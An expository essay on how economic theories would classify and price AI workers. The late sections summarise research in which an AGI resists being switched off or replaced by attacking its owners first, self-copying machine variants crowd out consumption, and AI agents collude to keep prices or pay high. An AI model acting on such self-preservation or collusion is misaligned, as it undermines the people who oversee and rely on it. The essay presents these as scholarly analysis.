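Bontadini and colleagues regard a firm that pays for tokens as, in substance, renting capital that somebody else owns. Suppose an industry pays $60 million in wages, earns $5 million from AI systems it owns, and spends $15 million on tokens. In the accounts, its income from AI capital is 8 per cent of its wage bill. If the token payments are counted as rent on capital, the figure is 33 per cent. The accounts record the $15 million as income of the AI companies, so the total for the whole economy is about right, but AI looks much less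 important to the industries that use it than it is. The 2025 standard fixes this only for users that have long licences, or that have a long-term contract for their own server and bear the risk on it. Most firms pay for AI as they use it, so the problem remains for them.

### Constant and variable capital

Marx instead asked where profit comes from if everyone buys and sells at fair prices. When a mill spins cotton, he argued, the value of the cotton and the worn-out part of the spindle passes into the yarn, while the spinner's work adds new value. He called the money spent on machines and materials constant capital, because its value passes into the product without growing. He called the money spent on wages variable capital, because it buys something that produces more value than it costs.

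Marx's notebooks, the *Grundrisse*, explain the difference with a worker who needs only half a day to produce what keeps him alive for a whole day. The employer pays him the value of half a day and gets a full day's work. If he is a spinner working an eight-hour day, he might use cotton and wear out equipment that together took twelve hours of labour to produce. The yarn is then worth twenty hours of labour. Twelve of these come from the cotton and equipment, four cover his wage, and four are surplus value, which in Marx's theory is the source of all profit, interest and rent.

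This account is most persuasive when every mill has the same machine. The first mill owner to buy a better spindle can sell yarn at the old price and keep the savings as extra profit. Once all the mills have it, competition brings down the price of yarn, and the spindle returns no more than it cost. *Machinery and Modern Industry*, a study guide to Marx's chapter on machines, calls it misleading to say that a machine "transfers" value, as if something physically moved from the spindle to the yarn, but it also says that machinery creates no new value.

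The Marxian and mainstream accounts are equivalent for most of the cost of an AI worker. Of the $3.75 an hour in the earlier example, $3.15 covers loss of value and running costs, which a Marxist would call old value passing into the product. The accounts differ over the remaining 60 cents, which is interest. To a mainstream economist, it is a cost of production like any other, because the investor could have lent the money elsewhere. In Marx's theory, it is the investor's share of surplus value that people produced somewhere in the economy.

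### Song's model of profit without workers

If surplus value comes only from people, an economy that replaces them with AI should run out of it. Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, puts this argument into equations. L is the total amount of work to do, α is the share that AI has actually taken over, w is the wage for a unit of work, and m is the cost of replacing a unit of people's work with AI. The value of machinery that firms had before AI is c₀, and e is surplus value per unit of wages. The model then has these parts:

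- Variable capital: v = w(1 − α)L
- Surplus value: s = e · v
- Constant capital: c = c₀ + mαL
- Organic composition of capital: Ω = c / v
- Rate of profit: r = s / (c + v)

Marx's organic composition of capital, Ω, compares what a business spends on machines and materials, c, with what it spends on wages, v. As α rises, c grows and v shrinks, so Ω rises. Song also shows that the rate of profit always falls, even if AI is cheaper than people, because replacing workers reduces the only source of surplus value.

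The table uses Song's values for the starting economy (L = 100, w = 1, e = 1.2 and c₀ = 40) and assumes that AI costs half as much as the people it replaces:

| Work taken over by AI | Wages (v) | Constant capital (c) | Surplus value (s) | Organic composition (Ω) | Rate of profit (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 40 | 120 | 0.4 | 86% |
| 50% | 50 | 65 | 60 | 1.3 | 52% |
| 90% | 10 | 85 | 12 | 8.5 | 13% |
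| 99% | 1 | 89.5 | 1.2 | 89.5 | 1% |

In Song's simulation, the cost of AI starts at more than four times the wage and falls over time. It matches the wage after 31 periods, and after 40 AI is technically able to do 99 per cent of the work. Firms don't replace that much labour until period 49, because they adopt AI gradually and only once it is profitable. By then the rate of profit is under 5 per cent. The inputs are invented, so these dates are not a forecast.

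New kinds of work could postpone the decline. People's total work shrinks only if AI takes over the remaining work faster, in proportion, than new work appears. When AI does half of all work and takes over another two percentage points a year, total work has to grow by 4 per cent a year to keep people as busy as before. When AI does 90 per cent, the same two points require growth of 20 per cent a year. Cutting wages would not help profits for long either. In the last row of the table, people add only 2.2 units of value, so even if they worked for nothing, the rate of profit would be about 2.5 per cent.

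The fall in the rate of profit depends on an assumption that Marx's theory does not require. Song keeps the value of the old machinery, c₀, at 40 throughout. But machinery wears out, and if AI workers build the replacements, these contain less and less human labour and so, in Marx's terms, less value. Suppose c₀ shrank in proportion to people's work and m were almost zero, as m is by the end of Song's simulation. With 99 per cent of the work automated, the rate of profit would then be 1.2 / (0.4 + 1), or 86 per cent, the same as at the start. The theory implies that total surplus value disappears as human workers are replaced, but the rate of profit need not fall with it.

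### Should the same work count the same?

Song assumes, without argument, that AGI creates no new value. The obvious objection is that a system that does everything a worker does should be counted as creating value in the same way. Suppose a person and an AI worker each prepare a set of accounts, and the client cannot tell the two sets apart and pays the same fee for each. With Song's numbers, the person has added 2.2 units of value for each unit of work, and the AI worker has added none.

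The half-day argument also seems to apply to machines. Suppose AI workers and robots make their own chips, run their own power stations and do all their own repairs, and that this takes 60 of every 100 hours they work. Their owner gets the other 40 hours, just as the mill owner gets the second half of the spinner's day. If a spinner produces surplus value by working longer than his upkeep requires, one would need a reason to deny that the machines do too.

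Marxists can reply that value is a relation between people, which no test of the finished product would detect. On this reading, value is how a society of separate producers keeps account of its members' working time. The spinner has to sell his time to live, but he can strike or bargain over the length of the day, so the size of the surplus depends on a contest between him and his employer. The owner of an AI worker has paid its maker in full and has nobody to bargain with. The spinner's employer and the AI worker's owner can therefore have identical accounts, although only the employer's involve this relation.

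The reply is consistent, but it makes the claim about AGI true by definition. It also weakens the conclusion about profit. In the self-maintaining economy, surplus value would be zero because no people work, yet the owners would still have the product of 40 hours in every 100 to consume or invest, which most people would call profit.

Mainstream economists reject the labour theory of value for reasons older than AI. Wine ageing in a cellar rises in price without any further work, and a good building plot can be expensive although nobody made it. They think a price depends on what buyers will pay for one more unit and on the cost of every scarce input, including time and land. Stiefenhofer asks whether an AGI that produces without people would invalidate the labour theory. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that once AI can reproduce a piece of mental work with little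 extra human labour, the labour in it explains neither its price nor its benefit to anyone. A Marxist could answer that the price would fall along with the labour, as the labour theory predicts. But the price would fall only as far as the cost of the chips, energy and land, which could stay well above zero however little human labour went into them. The mainstream theory clearly better explains what AI workers would cost and what their owners would earn.

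### Capital that builds and decides

An AI worker that could help make more AI workers would be hard for both theories to explain. The rental formula takes the machine's price as given. Suppose that of the $30,000 in the earlier example, $10,000 pays for materials and $20,000 for 500 hours of human work at $40 an hour. If AI workers take over those 500 hours at $3.75 an hour, the next machine costs $11,875. That lowers the rental price, which lowers the cost of building the machine after that. The machine price eventually settles at about $11,000 and the hourly cost at $1.94. Most of the remaining cost is for materials and power, along with interest and loss of value. One machine does 4,000 hours of work a year, enough to build eight more, so the supply of materials and electricity would limit the number of machines long before the supply of builders did.

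Mainstream economic models can account for AI that helps to produce new AI. The model that Bontadini and colleagues use has a separate sector for this, which reduces the price of AI. Marx's labour theory of value is harder to apply. If AI workers built the machines, mined the ore and generated the power, a new machine would contain no human labour. In Marx's terms, it would have no value to pass on to its products, so they would have no value either, and the theory could no longer explain why one product costs more than another.

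Neither theory deals much with capital that makes decisions. In the derivation, an investor decides whether to buy another machine by comparing it with a loan. Stiefenhofer's AGI capital would manage investment itself, so the number of machines would depend partly on the AI's goals. Even an AI worker that only carries out orders has to decide how to do so, and its owner may need to check its work for misunderstood instructions, as an employer does with an employee but not with a lathe. If an overseer paid $30 an hour spends one hour on every twenty hours of the AI's work, this adds $1.50 an hour to the $3.75.

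When the Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts was considering how to classify AI, it observed that the existing definition of intellectual property suited the products of intellect better than "something that is intellectual". It proposed widening the definition to cover systems that apply knowledge by themselves, and left AI under software.

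## The view that labour and capital are the wrong categories

Economists classify an accountant as labour and an AI worker that prepares accounts as capital, even though both do the same work. Some economists think these categories are wrong and would instead group inputs by what they contribute to production, regardless of who or what supplies it. The accountant and the AI worker would then belong to one group, and a porter and a forklift truck to another.

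### Hardware and software

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, proposed such a division in *The Hardware-Software Model* (2019). Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, give the fullest version. They start from physics. Producing anything takes physical action, which uses energy, and instructions for the action, which are information. Hardware, X, performs the action, and software, S, supplies the instructions:

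Output = F(X, S) = F(L + K, H + Ψ)

L is people's physical labour and K is physical capital, such as machines and buildings. H is people's cognitive work and Ψ is digital software, including AI.

The plus signs mean that inputs within a group can replace each other. A warehouse gains equally whether a porter or a forklift moves a crate, and a delivery plan is worth the same whether a clerk or a program drew it up. Hardware and software cannot replace each other like this. A plan alone cannot move a crate, and a forklift needs a driver or a program to do anything useful. Output is therefore zero if either X or S is zero, and the two are gross complements. Growiec and colleagues allow for a little substitution, since extra physical effort can sometimes make up for a poor plan.

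The longer form of the function shows what makes each input grow:

Y = F(ζN + K, A(hN + ψχK))

N is the number of workers, ζ the muscle power of each and h their skill. χ is the share of physical capital that is compute, and ψ is the quality of the algorithms. A is technical knowledge, which makes people's thinking and digital software, but not hardware, more productive. Growiec and colleagues reason that physical work varies only in quantity, so a lorry that carries twice the load counts as more hardware, while a better-organised assembly line counts as better software. People's thinking can grow only with their numbers, skill and knowledge. Digital software also grows with the stock of chips, because copying a program costs almost nothing.

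If machines did all the physical work and people did all the thinking, the function would become F(K, AhN), the textbook function of capital and labour. On this view, capital and labour worked as categories for industrial economies because, for a time, they roughly matched the division between physical work and thinking.

### Mechanisation and automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo call any transfer of a task from people to machines automation. Growiec and colleagues divide such transfers into mechanisation and automation. In mechanisation, machines replace muscle while people still supply the instructions, as with most spinning machines. In automation, software replaces people's instructions. An early example is the Jacquard loom of 1804, which took its pattern from punched cards.

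The distinction matters when drawing lessons from history. When machines replaced physical labour, people moved into work that needed thought, and the growing stock of machines made their thought more valuable. Growiec and colleagues call it "false comfort" to expect the same when software replaces thought, because machines did not replace thought in the Industrial Revolution. They exaggerate when they add that people have "long gone the way of horses" in physical labour, since by their own estimate physical tasks still made up 36 per cent of American labour in 2019.

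### From farming to full automation

A small economy can show how the scarce input changes. Suppose Y = 2XS/(X + S), which has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Each of 100 workers supplies one unit of muscle and four of thought, and every input earns its marginal product.

| Stage | Hardware (X) | Software (S) | Output | Pay per worker | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, leaving out land | 100 | 400 | 160 | 1.60 | 100% |
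| Industry | 2,000 | 400 | 667 | 5.61 | 84% |
| Software can do one of two thinking steps | 2,000 | 1,440 | 1,674 | 9.11 | 54% |
| Software can do both steps | 2,000 | 4,000 | 2,667 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Ten times as much of both inputs | 20,000 | 40,000 | 26,667 | 1.78 | under 1% |

Muscle is scarce in the farming economy and earns four-fifths of all income. Output there could not exceed 200, however much people knew. Industry adds 1,900 units of machinery, which makes thought the scarce input. Pay more than triples, and 99 per cent of it is now for thinking. More machines alone could not raise output above 800.

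Pay then depends on whether software can do every part of the thinking. In *Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021), a task has two steps, and neither can make up for a lack of the other. Suppose the steps are drafting contracts and approving them, and S = 4T₁T₂/(T₁ + T₂), where T₁ and T₂ are the amounts of drafting and approving. In the third row, software supplies 3,600 units of drafting but cannot approve anything. People do all the approving, and their pay rises to 9.11 because their approvals limit output. In the fourth row, the same software can also approve contracts. Thought is now plentiful, hardware is scarce, and pay drops to 1.78, half of it for muscle. A further tenfold increase in both hardware and software does not change pay.

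Growiec's example of the last change is photography. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak, while a team of fifteen founded Instagram, which Facebook bought two years later for over a billion dollars. The comparison is a little unfair, because Kodak's staff made cameras and film, while other companies employ the people who make Instagram users' phones. But once no step in sharing a picture needed an employee, more users no longer meant many more jobs.

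Growiec and colleagues think full automation is quite likely and make it their main scenario. Output would eventually grow as fast as compute, which they put at 20 to 30 per cent a year, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the world economy. Wages would stay flat if AI were a perfect substitute for human thought, and otherwise would rise more slowly than output. They assume that energy and raw materials never run short. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses the same framework, points out that the decisions of managers, politicians and generals are also tasks that production needs. The economy therefore moves from the third row to the fourth only if people hand those decisions to AI.

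### Estimates for the United States

Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka tried to measure the four inputs for 1968 to 2019. They used O*NET, an American database of almost 1,000 occupations, to score how manual each job is, and divided hours worked accordingly. They counted buildings as hardware and intellectual property as software. They divided other equipment according to who uses it, assuming that more manual jobs use equipment with less software.

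| Input | Growth per year | Contribution to annual GDP growth (percentage points) | The same, if the content of each job changes over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's physical labour | 0.8% | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Physical capital | 2.8% | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| People's cognitive work | 2.8% | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Digital software | 4.8% | 0.75 | 1.28 |

GDP grew by 2.7 per cent a year. The main estimates assume that each job stayed equally manual throughout the fifty years. For the last column, Growiec and colleagues used West German data on how the content of jobs had changed, and digital software overtook people's thinking as the largest contributor to growth. The ranking of the two therefore depends on how the content of jobs is measured.

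Human capital accumulation accounts for the largest part of growth in the main estimates. However, 1.5 percentage points of the 2.8 per cent growth in cognitive work come from technological progress, which is assumed to be constant. The other 1.3 points come from more hours in jobs that involve thinking.

They also chose the elasticities rather than estimating them: 0.83 between hardware and software, 0.36 between people's thought and digital software, and perfect substitution between muscle and machines. They picked values that roughly reproduce average growth, the average labour share and the pay premium for cognitive work, which is only about 10 per cent. The four inputs then account for almost all growth, but largely by construction. The low figure of 0.36 fits an economy in which software still needs people for some steps, but it is not evidence about whether software will keep needing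 them.

### How returns to intelligence saturate

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, draw the line in a different place. Kording is a neuroscientist and Marinescu a labour economist. Their intelligence sector contains the work that people can do remotely, and their physical sector contains the work that requires someone or something to be present. Surgery and classroom teaching are physical in this sense, although both take a great deal of thought. Each sector has its own capital, and workers move freely between the two. Total output is

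Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where P is the output of the physical sector, I is the output of the intelligence sector, and τ is the weight on the physical sector. Their main version sets τ at 0.2 and the elasticity of substitution at 0.6, which makes ρ about −0.67.

If P stays at 1 while I rises from 1 to 10, total output rises from 1 to 4.4. Raising I to 100 gives 8.7, raising it to 1,000 gives 10.5, and even infinite intelligence gives only 11.2. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they compare it to a baseball batter who would still miss some balls with an infinitely clever brain, because his reach is limited.

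Two more equations determine wages:

- Physical sector: P = [0.7K_P^ρ + 0.3L_P^ρ]^(1/ρ)
- Intelligence sector: I = [a^(1−r)K_I^r + (1 − a)^(1−r)L_I^r]^(0.94/r)

K_P is physical capital, K_I is AI capital, and L_P and L_I are the workers in each sector. The share of intelligence tasks that AI has taken over is a, and r is 0.55, which makes those tasks fairly easy to substitute for one another. As a rises, workers leave for the physical sector. This pushes wages down because more people share the same physical capital, but cheap intelligence pushes wages up by making physical work more productive. With these values the wage is proportional to (Y/L_P)^1.67, so it rises only when output grows by a larger percentage than the physical workforce.

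The next table uses their main values, with one unit of labour in total, 1.38 units of physical capital and 9 of AI capital. Output and the wage both start at 100.

| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in the physical sector | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18% | 100 | 100 | 86% |
| 30% | 60% | 394 | 133 | 29% |
| 60% | 76% | 492 | 129 | 22% |
| 90% | 93% | 560 | 116 | 18% |
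| 100% | 100% | 578 | 107 | 16% |

In Kording and Marinescu's model, the wage peaks when AI has taken over about 30 per cent of intelligence tasks. Marinescu has warned that wage growth may slow when AI does about a third of them, according to Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says*. The direction of these changes is more informative than their size. Output almost quadruples at first because the model begins with a large stock of idle AI, and Kording and Marinescu chose some of the weights to illustrate a wage that rises and then falls.

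The fall disappears if AI capital keeps growing. When it doubles every six months and automation takes five years, wages rise throughout and then, with the values above, level off at about seven times the starting wage. If the two sectors' outputs are gross substitutes and AI capital doubles only every two years, wages fall before automation is complete, but afterwards they can grow without limit.

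The evidence that intelligence saturates is weaker than the mathematics. Kording and Marinescu cite studies finding that each researcher produces less progress as the number of researchers grows, that computers added at most one percentage point a year to growth, and that Danish workers saved about 3 per cent of their time with chatbots. Slow adoption would explain the last two findings equally well. No one has measured the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors, so Kording and Marinescu borrow their most important number, 0.6, from studies of American manufacturing that use the division between capital and labour they want to replace.

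Their model does offer a useful test, because in it automation cannot lower wages unless the share of workers in the intelligence sector falls. In early data they cite, physical occupations such as food preparation were losing share instead, which would mean automation was still raising wages.

### Robots, surgeons and chips

Some inputs, such as chips, are hard to classify as physical or cognitive. Growiec and colleagues count chips as hardware, together with lorries and muscle, while Kording and Marinescu count them as AI capital, in the intelligence sector. This difference affects the forecasts. In both models, intelligence eventually becomes plentiful and earns a shrinking share of income. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of chips to prosper, because compute is part of the scarce hardware. In Kording and Marinescu's main version, the owners of chips receive a shrinking share of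 total income, and the rest goes to workers and the owners of physical capital.

A reader of *The Hardware-Software Framework*, Growiec's short summary for a general audience, objected that software is never disembodied, because it always runs on something. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that people and computers each supply both hardware and software, and their longer equation counts compute once as hardware and again through the software it runs. But although a chip in a data centre doesn't move goods, the simple version of the model counts it towards total physical action, just as it counts a lorry.

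Skilled manual work is just as hard to classify. In theory, L excludes all skill, so a surgeon's control of their hands counts as software and only the force the hands exert counts as hardware. In the American estimates, however, manual dexterity counts as physical work. As with human capital, a surgeon's pay is not split between the two, so there is no separate price with which to correct the estimates. Labour and capital are easier to tell apart, because a hospital pays the surgeon a salary and buys or leases the scanner.

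Robots are the hardest case for Kording and Marinescu, who treat physical work as difficult to automate because robots improve slowly. By an estimate they cite, the price of an industrial robot falls from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or roughly 5 per cent a year, while the price of AI for a given task halves every six months. But price is a poor measure of what a robot arm can do. If poor control is holding robots back, better AI would make existing arms more useful. A reader of their article similarly objected that AI could design better robots and the factories to build them. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) measures which jobs robots could do if AI let them generalise across tasks, objects and environments. It treats the result as an upper bound, since firms often do not adopt what is technically possible.

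Growiec's framework fits this case better, because software can replace the thought in manual work as well as in office work. Kording and Marinescu reply that if robots did replace people at scale, one could rename the two sectors the "human domain" and the "machine domain" and keep the equations. The model would then no longer distinguish physical from cognitive work, only work done by people from work done by machines. If capital could replace all labour, wages could fall no further than the rental price of a machine that does the same work, although Kording and Marinescu say they would fall to zero.

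### What the new categories leave out

Dividing inputs by what they do explains why a worker's thought can lose value even when the worker is as good at the job as ever, which is hard to see from totals of capital and labour. But this division does not show who gets paid, because it counts both the accountant and the AI worker as software, although the accountant keeps the fee and the AI worker's fee goes to its owner.

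Growiec and colleagues have to bring back the division between labour and capital to work out what people earn. They calculate the labour share by adding people's part of the income from hardware to people's part of the income from software. Kording and Marinescu likewise separate labour from capital within each sector before they can calculate a wage.

In the fourth row of the first table, output is 2,667. The 100 workers earn a total of 178 for their muscle and thought, and the owners of the machines and software receive the other 2,489. A typical worker's income is 1.78 if a few investors own everything, but 26.67 if the workers own the same machines and software in equal shares.

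## Whether being owned makes a worker capital

Ownership determines who receives the income from an AI worker. Mainstream economists also use it to classify the worker as labour or capital, whereas Growiec and others classify inputs by function, whether or not they are owned. The disagreement is older than AI, because economists also had to classify working animals and, under slavery, people.

### Draught animals

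Adam Smith classed a farmer's working cattle both as capital and as labourers. In *Of the Division of Stock*, a chapter of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he counted the price of the cattle as fixed capital, like the farmer's tools, because the farmer profits by keeping them. He counted their feed as circulating capital, like the wages and upkeep of farm servants, because the farmer profits by parting with it. In his chapter on the parts of a price, he treated the upkeep of the cattle and the pay of the labourers as a single part of the price of corn. Elsewhere in the book he called the cattle "productive labourers", just like the farmer's servants. Marx quoted this and sarcastically called it a fine compliment to the servants.

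Adam Smith classed a farmer's ox as both capital and a productive labourer. The two classifications are consistent, because the first depends on how the farmer used his money and the second on what the ox adds to the harvest. But Smith did not think that capital had to be something one person could own and sell to another. He also counted a free workman's acquired skill as fixed capital, because it had cost something to acquire and would repay the expense.

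In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief wrote that people's role as the most important factor of production was bound to diminish, as the role of horses in farming had when tractors arrived. The United States had about 21 million horses and mules in 1900, around 26 million at the peak during the First World War, and only about 3 million in 1960. A horse already worked for no more than its keep, so it could not compete with a tractor by working for less. If its keep cost $100 a year and a tractor could do the same work for $80, the farmer lost $20 a year by keeping the horse and did not replace it with another horse.

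Horses owned no land, shares or tractors, so they had nothing else to live on when their work lost its value. Many people own such assets, though some own almost nothing. People can also vote for pensions or for taxes on the owners of machines. Farmers bred as many horses as they needed, but nobody adjusts the number of people to the demand for their work.

Leontief's comparison fits AI workers better than it fits people. In the earlier example, power and repairs cost 90 cents per hour of work. The owner would switch the AI worker off once an hour of its work sold for less than that.

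### Slavery in the United States

American law treated enslaved people as property. Owners bought and sold them, mortgaged them, hired them out and left them to heirs, often separating parents from children. Frederick Douglass, who escaped from Maryland in 1838 and became a leading abolitionist, wrote in his *Narrative* (1845) that he earned up to $1.50 a day caulking ships in Baltimore. He made the agreement, did the work and collected the money, but every Saturday he had to hand all of it to Hugh Auld, who held him in slavery, while a free caulker kept his pay for the same job. For a few months Auld let him find his own work and keep whatever he earned above $3 a week, out of which he had to buy his food, clothes and tools. Auld then ended the arrangement.

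Owners recorded enslaved people as wealth, and the economists Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman have estimated their market value. Using the best available figures for prices and numbers, they concluded that before the Civil War it was between one and two years of national income for the whole United States, and up to three years of income in the South. In the first half of the nineteenth century, this was more than the value of all American industrial and transport capital, according to HuffPost. Land was so plentiful that owning it made few people rich, but adding the value of enslaved people brought the South's ratio of wealth to income close to Europe's.

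Piketty and Zucman do not regard the value of enslaved people as national wealth in the ordinary sense. They say it has more to do with appropriation and power than with saving. Owners counted the value of enslaved people's future work as an asset, but no balance sheet included what those people had lost.

The price of an enslaved person depended on the income the owner expected. Owners often hired people out by the year, usually with the hirer paying for food and clothing, and the annual hire was commonly between a tenth and a fifth of the price. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that owners earned about 10 per cent a year on the price, about as much as successful New England textile mills earned. The rest of the hire made up for age, illness, death and the chance of escape, much as the rental price of a machine includes its loss of value. Other historians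 have disputed much of the book, especially its mild account of how owners treated the people they held, but few now doubt that slavery was profitable.

Mark Stelzner and Sven Beckert inferred income from the valuations of enslaved people. They estimated that rising output per enslaved worker produced between 18.7 and 24.3 per cent of the growth in American commodity output per head from 1839 to 1859, according to Equitable Growth's *New research shows slavery's central role in U.S. economic growth*. Enslaved people were 12 per cent of the population in 1859. Such estimates depend on assumptions about interest rates and lifespans, because the price of an enslaved person reflected what buyers expected to take from that person's work over many years.

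Historical income accounts divide the value of enslaved people's work between their upkeep and their owners' property income. For the period up to 1860, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson's *Unequal Gains* (2016) adds up free workers' earnings, property income and enslaved people's upkeep, as the two explain on the website Naked Capitalism. If a field hand's work was worth $150 a year and the owner spent $50 on his upkeep, the other $100 was the owner's property income. Had the same man been free and received the full value of his work, all $150 would have been labour income, so labour's share would have been higher even though the crop was the same.

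Emancipation did not transfer the whole $100. Freed people received no land, and many became sharecroppers who gave a landowner half the crop. Southern states also passed laws to stop them changing employers. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch, in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977), estimated that freed people in the rural South worked between 28 and 37 per cent fewer hours per head than under slavery. Adults worked shorter days, and many women and children left the fields. Picking cotton for an hour was the same work as before, but freed people could now choose how many hours they worked.

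Being property did not make people reproducible the way machines are. Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, and their numbers then grew almost entirely through births. When demand for cotton rose, the price of enslaved people more than doubled between the mid-1840s and 1860. In contrast, investors responded to high profits on looms by adding more looms, which kept the price of a loom's work close to its cost, whoever owned the looms.

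### What an AI worker would earn if it owned itself

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson makes this argument about emulations, computer models of particular human brains that can do whatever the original person could do. If an emulation's work sells for more than the emulation costs to run, somebody can profit by running another copy. The extra copies compete with the existing ones and lower the wage, so copying stays profitable only until the wage falls to roughly the cost of running a copy. This would happen even if most emulations refused to be copied, because a few willing ones could supply as many workers as employers wanted.

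The same reasoning applies to other AI workers. Suppose the AI accountant in the earlier example has no owner and borrows $30,000 to buy the machine it runs on. While AI accountants are scarce and charge $20 an hour, it keeps $65,000 a year after costs, the same as an owner would have kept. Other AI accountants then borrow to run copies of themselves, until the price falls to $3.75 an hour, which just covers the AI accountant's costs. If it had bought the machine with savings, it would still have $2,400 a year, but as interest on those savings rather than pay for its work.

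A person competing with AI accountants would therefore face the same price whether or not the AIs were owned. A limit on copying would affect the price more. If the law allowed only a fixed number of AI accountants, an hour of their work could still sell for $20, and ownership would determine who kept the extra $16.25.

Hanson's argument assumes that copies compete with each other. This is less certain for AI systems than for people, since a thousand copies of one model might all refuse to work for less than $10. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence that something similar happened at German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. They add that AI agents may be able to read each other's source code before acting. In theory, two agents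 could then cooperate in a single encounter where people would betray each other, because each can make its cooperation depend on the other's program. A group of AI workers could use the same method to keep their pay high, although each new developer with a cheaper model would weaken the agreement.

### Machines that choose between goods and copies

People might own every AI worker and still lose the income. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how this could happen in a competitive economy. Firms use machines and electricity to produce consumer goods and new machines. People own the firms and the electricity, and decide how much electricity each machine gets. But the software on each machine determines how the machine's output is divided between consumer goods and new machines, and copies itself onto every machine it makes.

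A simple version uses the production function Y = 9HE/(H + E), where H is the number of machines and E, the supply of electricity, is fixed at 1. Machines last for one period, so each must make one replacement to keep the number constant. Consumption is highest with two machines. Output is then 6, of which 2 replace the machines and 4 are consumer goods.

An error in copying could produce a variant that makes 1.1 copies of itself instead of 1. If buyers cannot tell it from the others, it gets the same electricity and its numbers grow by a tenth each period. Starting as one machine in a thousand, it would be as numerous as the normal machines after about 73 periods. Variants that copy themselves faster could then displace it.

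| Stage | Machines | Output | New machines | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for consumers | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Variant equals the normal machines in number | 4 | 7.2 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Only machines that make machines | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

No variant can displace the machines in the last row, because there is only enough output for each to replace itself. The economy produces more than at the start, but people consume nothing. In this equilibrium the prices of machines and electricity are both zero, so the owners earn nothing from their assets despite having full legal title to them.

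Perfect information could prevent this. If buyers could read each machine's software, they would pay nothing for machines that overproduce copies. Firms would then give those machines less electricity, and the machines would die out. Ely and Szentes's main result is that very good but imperfect information is not enough. A variant that makes a fraction ε too many copies has an advantage of ε in each period. Buyers may notice and pay less for it, but for small ε this slows its growth only in proportion to ε². Suppose the reduction in growth is 20ε². With ε at 0.1, the reduction is 0.2, twice the advantage, and the variant disappears. With ε at 0.01, the reduction is only 0.002 against an advantage of 0.01, so the variant spreads. Better monitoring would raise the 20, but a variant with a small enough ε would still spread.

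The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that software copies itself onto new machines. At present, developers decide which model to run on new chips and can return to an older version if a new one behaves badly. This is closer to cattle breeding than to natural selection. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks predicted that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich object on related grounds that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, and they find his argument unconvincing as it stands. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026) describes the selection pressures on AI models as relatively benign. Its main exception is military AI, where armed forces select for obedience and the danger comes from the people who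 give the orders.

Ely and Szentes's model would become more relevant if AI systems took over the training of new models and the design of data centres. Their model does not specify how long the change would take. A tendency to make 1 per cent too many copies would take almost 700 periods to spread from one machine in a thousand to half of them, so people would have many chances to notice that they had less to consume.

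### AI as a buyer

An AI that could spend money would also affect what the economy produces. In Hadfield and Koh's example, somebody gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have to choose products, pay suppliers and set prices. Other agents would shop on behalf of people.

No one can give a shopping agent a complete description of what they want, so it will sometimes buy the wrong thing. If a million agents make unrelated mistakes, these mostly cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. If all the agents run on the same model and favour the same marketplace, the mistakes add up and prices become misleading for everyone, including people who do their own shopping.

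These agents spend other people's money. An AI that kept its own earnings would be a consumer as well as a worker, unlike any machine in the standard theory of capital. It would buy what served its own goals, perhaps chips and electricity, and firms would produce more of those.

### The case for AI economic rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that people would be safer if AGIs could make contracts, own property and sue for damage. They use OpenAI's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They expect such systems to have some goals that people do not share, because nobody knows how to prevent this.

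An owner would want to replace an AGI that shared 40 per cent of the owner's goals with one that shared 80 per cent. The AGI would want to avoid this, since it could not pursue its goals after being switched off. Each side would therefore have reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein represent this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

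A promise not to attack would not help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side and leaves both able to trade again. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking:

| | AGI attacks | AGI trades |
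|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AGI 0 |
| **People trade** | People 0, AGI 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

The table supports a weaker conclusion than Salib and Goldstein draw. Trading is best for each side only if it expects the other to trade too. If people expect an attack, they get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so war remains a possible equilibrium.

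The result also depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value people put on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth only a fraction δ of the one before, even an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With daily trades, both sides could value gains a year away at a fifth less than immediate ones and still prefer to trade, but with monthly trades, they would no longer prefer to trade if they valued those gains at just 1 per cent less.

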